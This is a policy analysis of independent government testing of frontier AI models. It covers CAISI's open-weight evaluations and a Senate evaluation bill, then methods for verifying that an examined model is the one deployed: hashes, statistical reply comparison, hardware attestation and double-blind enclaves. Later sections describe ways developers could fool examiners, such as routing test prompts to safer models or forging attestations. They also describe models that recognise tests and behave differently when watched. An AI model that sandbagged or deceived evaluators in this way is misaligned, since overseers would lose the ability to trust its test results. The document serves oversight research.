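### Testing open-weight models without permission

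CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its results a month later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under their own control. They never sent a question to Z.ai's service. They first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that they had set the model up correctly.

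They then tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. They also tried to hijack it with malicious text hidden in emails and documents, and asked it for help with cyberattacks and sensitive biology.

In one of the tests, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI built the test and keeps its tasks private, so Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 on them. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

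The same thing had happened a few months earlier with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed like one about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

In these evaluations CAISI had all three parts of independence: it chose what to test, ran the machines and wrote the conclusions. Neither developer could see the questions, substitute another model or veto the report. However, CAISI had a stake in the result, because its tasks include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, and a finding that Chinese models lag behind suits that aim. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the public tests, but only CAISI can repeat PortBench.

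The comparison was weaker for the American models, which CAISI accessed through online services. For the capability tests, it used versions with the outer safeguards switched off.

### What the weights couldn't tell CAISI

CAISI could learn little from the weights about how Z.ai had made the model. It didn't have the training data, the earlier versions or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, but it couldn't find out whether Z.ai's staff knew this, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results and CAISI had no right to the company's internal records. A regulator that wants to check a claim about thorough testing would need those records as well as the weights.

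CAISI had the weights, so it could also have retrained GLM-5.2 to stop refusing dangerous requests, as a determined user might. Instead, it tested only the version Z.ai had published, and it acknowledges that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. This hardly matters for some tasks, such as ten exercises in writing software exploits, in which GLM-5.2 never refused.

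Timing is a harder problem. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. In their tests, Kimi K3 took over a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

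If the testers had waited until the weights were public, they could have run every test they wanted, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To test an open-weight model independently while the result can still affect its release, an agency needs the weights before they are published. That requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to provide them.

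The White House framework for early access didn't fill this gap. As of August, it exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. A common objection is that reviews are pointless because users can remove a model's guardrails, sometimes within minutes. He replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. The objection is also much stronger against testing a model's refusals than against testing its abilities. Removing guardrails doesn't remove a model's ability to write working exploits, and an agency would want to know about that ability before the release.

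### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the two senators introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, while the White House was warning that regulation could hold back American companies in competition with China. The bill would give the Department of Energy the legal right that CAISI lacks. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start such a training run.

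On request, a developer would have to provide whatever the department needed for its evaluations. The U.S. Senate text lists code, training data, weights, the "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about the training and the model's design.

"Interface engine" is probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. The list leaves out meeting minutes, incident reports and the developer's own test results, although the department could argue that it needs them.

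The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would offer classified testing, using attackers as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. It would also give each developer a formal report on its system. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

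The bill bans release only by developers that refuse to take part, and it counts publishing the weights as a release. The daily fine has no upper limit. But a developer that handed over everything could still sell a model that failed every test. The programme seems designed more to gather evidence for a later law than to license models.

A more practical weakness is that the bill has no rules on how the Department of Energy should store the weights, who may use them, when it must delete them or who pays if someone steals them. The bill also provides no money. The department is a reasonable choice of custodian because it already has supercomputers, classified networks and staff used to keeping secrets. However, a developer would have to trust the department to keep the weights secure.

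The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. As of February 2026, it hadn't become law.

### Chips, software and staff

To run a model at a useful speed, an agency has to fit its weights into the memory of specialised chips. NVIDIA's H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes:

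2,000 ÷ 141 = 14.2, so at least 15 chips

These chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 256 gigabytes after the weights are loaded. Each conversation with the model also uses memory, and a long one can take up many gigabytes, so an agency that wanted to run hundreds of long tests at once would need at least a third server. The newer B300 chip has roughly twice the memory, so one server of eight would have just enough for the weights.

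The format of the weights makes a large difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

| Task | Memory | H200 chips, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run one trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 TB | 15 |
| Run three trillion parameters at two bytes each | 6 TB | 43 |
| Run three trillion parameters at four bits each | 1.5 TB | 11 |
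| Retrain all of one trillion parameters | about 16 TB | 114 |

The last row assumes a common training method that uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. Examiners can often use far less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

A government can afford the chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, three servers cost about $1,700 a day, or $630,000 a year. Secure servers would cost more, but an agency without a supercomputer may be able to rent those too. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes plans for a commercial AI cloud inside data centres that the government has approved for classified work. An agency that rented servers this way would depend on a contractor, though not on the developer.

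Software may cause more trouble. Open-weight models run on public programs that many people have already debugged. A closed model may run only on the developer's private software, and an agency that had to rebuild that software could introduce errors that made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. CAISI checked for such errors by reproducing published scores. An unreleased model has none, so the agency would again depend on the developer, at least to provide scores for this check.

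Staff also have to make choices that affect the results. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use that version for its own customers. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a team that didn't know about it would have underestimated the model.

### Security levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, proposed a scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a facility should probably be able to stop.

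| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individual hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought companies couldn't yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so. The draft SL5 standard from 2026 is an attempt to work out what reaching SL5 would require.

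For a transfer, the agency's facility should rate at least as high on RAND's scale as the developer's. If the developer protects its weights at SL3 and the agency at SL2, a criminal group that couldn't steal them from the developer could steal the agency's copy. RAND also advised keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

The statements on Venado don't include a rating on this scale. Its isolation from the internet and the armed delivery make remote theft much harder, and people doing classified work undergo background checks. These measures do little to stop a trusted administrator who decides to copy the weights, and SL3 already requires protection against insiders. A regulator would need to know who can access the stored files and whether one person can do it alone.

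Security also varies too much among government facilities to judge them as a group. The US government keeps nuclear secrets at Los Alamos, but it failed to protect email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. An independent security rating of the specific building and network, shared with the developer before any transfer, would be more useful than an assurance that a government agency will hold the model.

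### Bare weights and the finished product

A chatbot consists of more than a model's weights. The developer also adds written instructions that the user never sees, filters that screen questions and answers, tools such as web search, and staff or software that look for misuse. An agency that receives only the weights has none of these.

| Part of the product | Effect on a test if it is missing |
|---|---|
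| Filters | The model answers requests that the product would block |
| Hidden instructions | The model may behave better or worse than the product |
| Tools and the software that lets the model use them | The model can do less than the product |
| Monitoring of accounts | Misuse looks easier than it is, because nobody bans the user |

Testing bare weights can make a product look more or less dangerous than it is. CAISI partly addresses this by distinguishing safeguards trained into the model from those the developer builds around it. When testing refusals, it ran the American models with both kinds in place, as the public would use them, and GLM-5.2 with only the trained-in safeguards, as someone who had downloaded it would. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

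Some questions are better answered by testing the bare model than the service built on it. In 2025, CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model censored politically sensitive answers. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the censorship was apparently part of the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. An examiner with only an online account would have had trouble telling the two apart.

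A regulator should set up its tests according to whose behaviour worries it. A thief would have the weights without the filters and could add tools, so a test of what a thief could do should give the model good tools and no filters. CAISI did something close to this in its hacking tests, where the models ran inside software that let them take up to 300 steps per task. A test of what an ordinary customer could do needs the whole product, including the developer's filters and instructions. The regulator could ask for copies of these along with the weights, but its copies would go out of date whenever the developer changed the filters or instructions, which it can do at any time without changing the model.

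A regulator also cannot simply borrow a copy that another part of the government already has. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model built to that specification could behave quite differently from the public version, even if both have the same name.

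## Checking that the examined model is the deployed model

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it knew which weights it was running because it had downloaded and loaded them itself. An examiner working on the developer's servers sees only the replies and has to work out which model wrote them. The developer could have connected the examiner's account to a more cautious model than the one its customers use.

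The regulator can also test the wrong model by accident, because developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, update them often and keep several versions in service at once. The regulator would then learn little about the safety of the deployed version, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

LMArena is a website that shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which answer they prefer and ranks the models by the votes. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The downloadable weights were from a different version.

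LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison also quotes, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters. LMArena also ranked the released version, which came 32nd according to a social media post in Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

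Meta had partly disclosed the difference by including the word "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name. Outsiders could also download the released weights and compare the two versions themselves, which they couldn't have done with a closed model.

### Altered models on sale

Many companies rent out access to open-weight models, and anyone can compare these services with the weights the developer published. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 such services in the summer of 2024, through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights, some by more than if the company had switched to an entirely different model. If the tests had a 5% false alarm rate, as in the paper's simulations, chance would explain only one or two of the eleven.

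The test can't show why a service differs. A company might have compressed the weights, added a hidden watermark to the text or made a mistake in its software.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers of closed models, reports that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official models on two sets of test questions. Resellers can save money by serving a cheaper model, while a developer under examination wants to look safe, so the resellers' record is a poor guide to how often developers would cheat. It does show that customers may not notice a substitution by themselves.

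### Fixing a fingerprint in advance

A cryptographic hash, the short string that an agency could use to detect changes to a bank's files, can also tie a test to a particular set of weights:

1. Before the examination, the developer computes the hash of the weights it plans to release and gives it to the regulator.
2. During the examination, the examiner computes the hash of the weights on the test machine.
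3. After the release, the regulator has someone compute the hash of the weights that serve customers.

If all three hashes match, the weights are the same.

A matching hash is little better than the developer's own assurance if the developer controls the machine that computes it. A program on that machine could print the expected hash while the chips run another model. Even if the examiner brings a trusted program to compute the hash, the developer's operating system could give that program the right file and load a different one onto the chips.

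A hash also changes with any change to the weights, so a compressed version won't match the original even if it behaves almost identically. The developer would have to supply a hash for every version in service and document how it made each version. The hashes should also cover the hidden instructions and filters, since a developer could change those to make a model more cautious without changing the weights.

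### Comparing the replies

An examiner can look for a substitution without touching the machine, by sending the same prompts to the account the developer provided and to the public service. Suppose a substitute answers differently on 3% of prompts, and replies are otherwise perfectly repeatable. Each random prompt then has a 97% chance of missing the difference. The chance that at least one of 99 prompts reveals it is:

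1 − 0.97<sup>99</sup> = 95%

The number of prompts rises quickly as the difference becomes rarer.

| Share of prompts with a different answer | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Examiners might never detect a substitute model with everyday prompts if it differs from the deployed model only on questions about biological weapons. They should therefore take many of their prompts from the subject that worries them, although a developer can recognise these prompts more easily and the public service may block them.

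Real replies are also much less repeatable than in the example. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, switched this randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services running two small open-weight models. The replies never exactly matched what the same models produced on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in software and how the chips do arithmetic. An examiner who treated every mismatch as a substitution would therefore also accuse honest developers.

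Gao and colleagues get around this by comparing patterns across many replies. They give both services the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, ask them to continue each for up to 50 tokens, and collect an average of 10 replies per prompt from each service. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions where the tokens match. If one model wrote all the replies, replies from different services should match as closely as replies from the same service.

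Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies from the same service agree at 12 positions on average, but a reply from one service and a reply from the other agree at only 9. The distance between the services is:

12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

If the two services run identical models, the distance between their replies should be close to zero. To judge whether a distance of 6 is too large to be chance, the examiner can shuffle the replies between the services at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the services probably run different models.

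In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. In a harder variant that compared characters rather than tokens, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama-3.1 only 75% of the time. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than $1, so a regulator could afford to repeat the test every day.

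The test is sensitive enough to complicate a safety examination. Gao and colleagues gave one model a small amount of extra training on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. A version that the developer has retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests will differ from the public one for a legitimate reason, and the test can't show whether the developer made other changes. The regulator would need records of the retraining, or would have to do the retraining itself, starting from the public version.

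An unreleased model has no public service to compare it with, so the examiner could instead compare the test account with one that the developer's researchers use. This is consistent with the European Commission's power to ask for the same access that employees have.

### Sending the examiner to a different model

A developer that knows which account belongs to the examiner can give that account a different model from the one the public uses. If the developer can also recognise the examiner's prompts, comparing that account with the public service may not reveal the difference. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that checks incoming prompts against well-known tests and sends any that match to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. The examiner would then get the same replies from both accounts, while ordinary customers got replies from the cheaper model.

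The developer can also use a substitute model for only some replies. Cai and colleagues applied the test from Gao and colleagues to a service that mixed replies from a compressed model with replies from the original. When a fifth of the replies came from the compressed model, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service using only the original model. A larger sample, or a substitute that behaved less like the original, would make detection easier. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test, tried on 16 models, that also estimates what share of the replies came from a substitute.

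Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues gave three other companies' models the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and this usually changed their answers about their identity. Models also rarely gave correct answers about their own size or compression.

The best defence is for examiners to make some of their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. They could open accounts under other names, pay for them like any customer and write new prompts that resemble customers' requests. Like the FDA's surprise visits, these tests would give no warning, and examiners wouldn't need a visa to run them. A developer that couldn't pick out the examiners' requests would have to give the safer model to nearly everyone, which would remove most of the reason for having a substitute. But undisclosed accounts can't reach the version without safeguards,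 because the developer doesn't sell it.

A passed test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating the result as a certificate that a service is faithful.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

Attestation deals with the main weakness of the hash, which is that the developer's software reports it. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out the rest of the computer, including the owner's administrators. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how an examination could use one:

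1. The enclave starts, and the chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key built into it. The developer and the examiner check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and check that the software is the version they both approved.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and the examiner sends the tests in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
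4. The enclave computes hashes of the weights and the tests, runs the tests and produces a signed statement that links both hashes to the result.

After the release, the developer can serve customers from another enclave, which stops if the weights don't have the hash from the audit. The enclave can also sign each reply, so that a customer can check that the audited model produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. Signing would also help developers by revealing an insider who tampered with a deployed model.

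Enclaves on recent AI chips slow a model down only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA H100. Inside the enclave, it produced 3% fewer tokens per second than outside when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% fewer when handling one at a time.

Attestation covers only what the chip measures. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Inference, which uses enclaves to summarise messages without letting Meta read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that undermined this privacy. Meta has fixed them all, but the report warns that any input the chip doesn't measure can open the system to attack. In an AI examination, a signed statement might cover the weights but leave out the hidden instructions. The developer could then use those instructions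 to tell the model to be careful during the test without invalidating the signature.

Another security firm, CENSUS, tested attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 chips. Its paper *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* found that the basic protections worked as intended but the system had weaknesses that needed fixing.

### When the developer owns the hardware

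A developer that owns its servers has physical access to the hardware. Research published in 2025 showed that people with such access could defeat the protections of widely used processors by interfering with the memory, in some cases with cheap equipment. In some of these attacks, researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. A developer with such a key could sign a false statement about which model it was running, and the statement would pass the examiner's checks.

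Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker who has physical possession of the machine, and these attacks target that encryption. They note that examiners can refuse attestations from systems with a known flaw, but this doesn't help until someone discloses the flaw.

In *Move fast, make shit*, the engineer who blogs as deeglaze argues that customers always have to trust the company that hosts their machines, because someone with physical access can break any system. He adds that attacking customers makes no business sense for a host. This is much less reassuring when an AI developer hosts the enclave for its own examination than when a bank rents one from a cloud company, because the developer has a strong reason to influence the result and can keep the hardware for years.

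If the enclave were moved to the agency's building, the agency's staff could instead use a physical attack to steal the weights. A data centre that belongs to neither side would be safer for both, provided that neither could visit the machines alone. As another precaution, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A developer would then have to break all of them to fake the result, but a thief would need to break only one to get the weights or the questions.

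### Tests that neither side can see

An enclave can also keep the examiner's questions from the developer by technical means. The European Commission, by contrast, has to order a provider to switch off its logs and trust that it obeyed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing don't protect both sides' secrets well enough, especially the evaluators'.

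*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Each side uploaded its secret material and a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fake versions, and both sides read and approved it before the enclave ran it on the secret material. In place of real secrets, the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, as Anthropic's model and five rows from a public biology dataset as the institute's questions.

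Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of their design with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested a much larger model inside enclaves in June 2026 and also read its internal signals as it ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma work at Tinfoil, the company that supplied the platform.

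The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026, when two outside bodies tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and that Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

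| Trial | Model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | NVIDIA H100 | 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, at four bits each | Ordinary processor | 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight NVIDIA H200s | 33–38% longer than without enclaves |
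| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | AI chips in Google Cloud | No figure in the announcements |

At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that needed a billion tokens of answers would take about 17 years. The enclave caused only a small part of this delay, because the same processor produced only 2.04 tokens per second without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect much lower overheads on AI chips with built-in enclaves, and Pour Demain's result supports this.

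Most of Pour Demain's overhead came from reading the internal signals. The AI chips work at full speed inside an enclave, but their traffic with the main processor has to be encrypted. Normally there is little traffic, because the software records the instructions for one token and replays them. But when the tool reads the signals, the processor has to send hundreds of instructions separately for each token. Without the tool, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could remove some of the extra delay.

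In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. Pour Demain's test was fast enough to be useful, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention a developer taking part. Pour Demain presumably ran a compressed version of GLM-5.1, because at two bytes per parameter the model wouldn't have fitted into the memory of eight H200s. A regulator would have to ask whether customers get that version too. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although other settings also differed.

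The Google trial used a small model on Google's own cloud, so the company being tested owned the hardware. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the trial, focuses on keeping the prompts and weights secret. It doesn't describe a way for customers to check that the public Gemini service runs the weights the evaluators tested.

Joint approval also gives the developer some control over the examination. Participants in the 2024 session spent nearly all of its 28 minutes agreeing on the program. A developer that disliked a test could refuse to approve it or keep asking for changes. A regulator would need the right to run a test once a neutral reviewer had confirmed that the program didn't copy the weights.

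In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave releases only a single overall result. This protects the secrets well, but it means an examiner can't read a strange answer and follow it up. CAISI is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can pass all these checks and still behave differently for customers, because the same weights can respond differently to a test and to ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) calls a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". A model that had this ability and was capable of deception could appear harmless to examiners and act otherwise after release, even if its hash matched and its attestation was genuine.

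Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July 2026 incident, which may be partly because they recognised it as a test. No check that the examined model is the deployed model could have shown whether this was a reason.

No custody arrangement rules out the possibility that a model can detect it is being tested. Running the weights in an agency's own building may even make detection easier, if an offline machine with invented users looks less like normal use. Testing through undisclosed accounts on the public service is probably harder to detect, but the prompts can still look like a test.

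Examiners can look for signs that a model has recognised a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading this reasoning. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Examiners with access to a model's internals could also try to suppress the signals that accompany its recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Pour Demain's design for testing in enclaves allows this kind of intervention.

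Examiners can also compare test results with records of real use, but they need the developer's own logs as well as the model to do so. If the model almost never tries to get around a restriction in tests but often does so in the logs, the tests are misleading.
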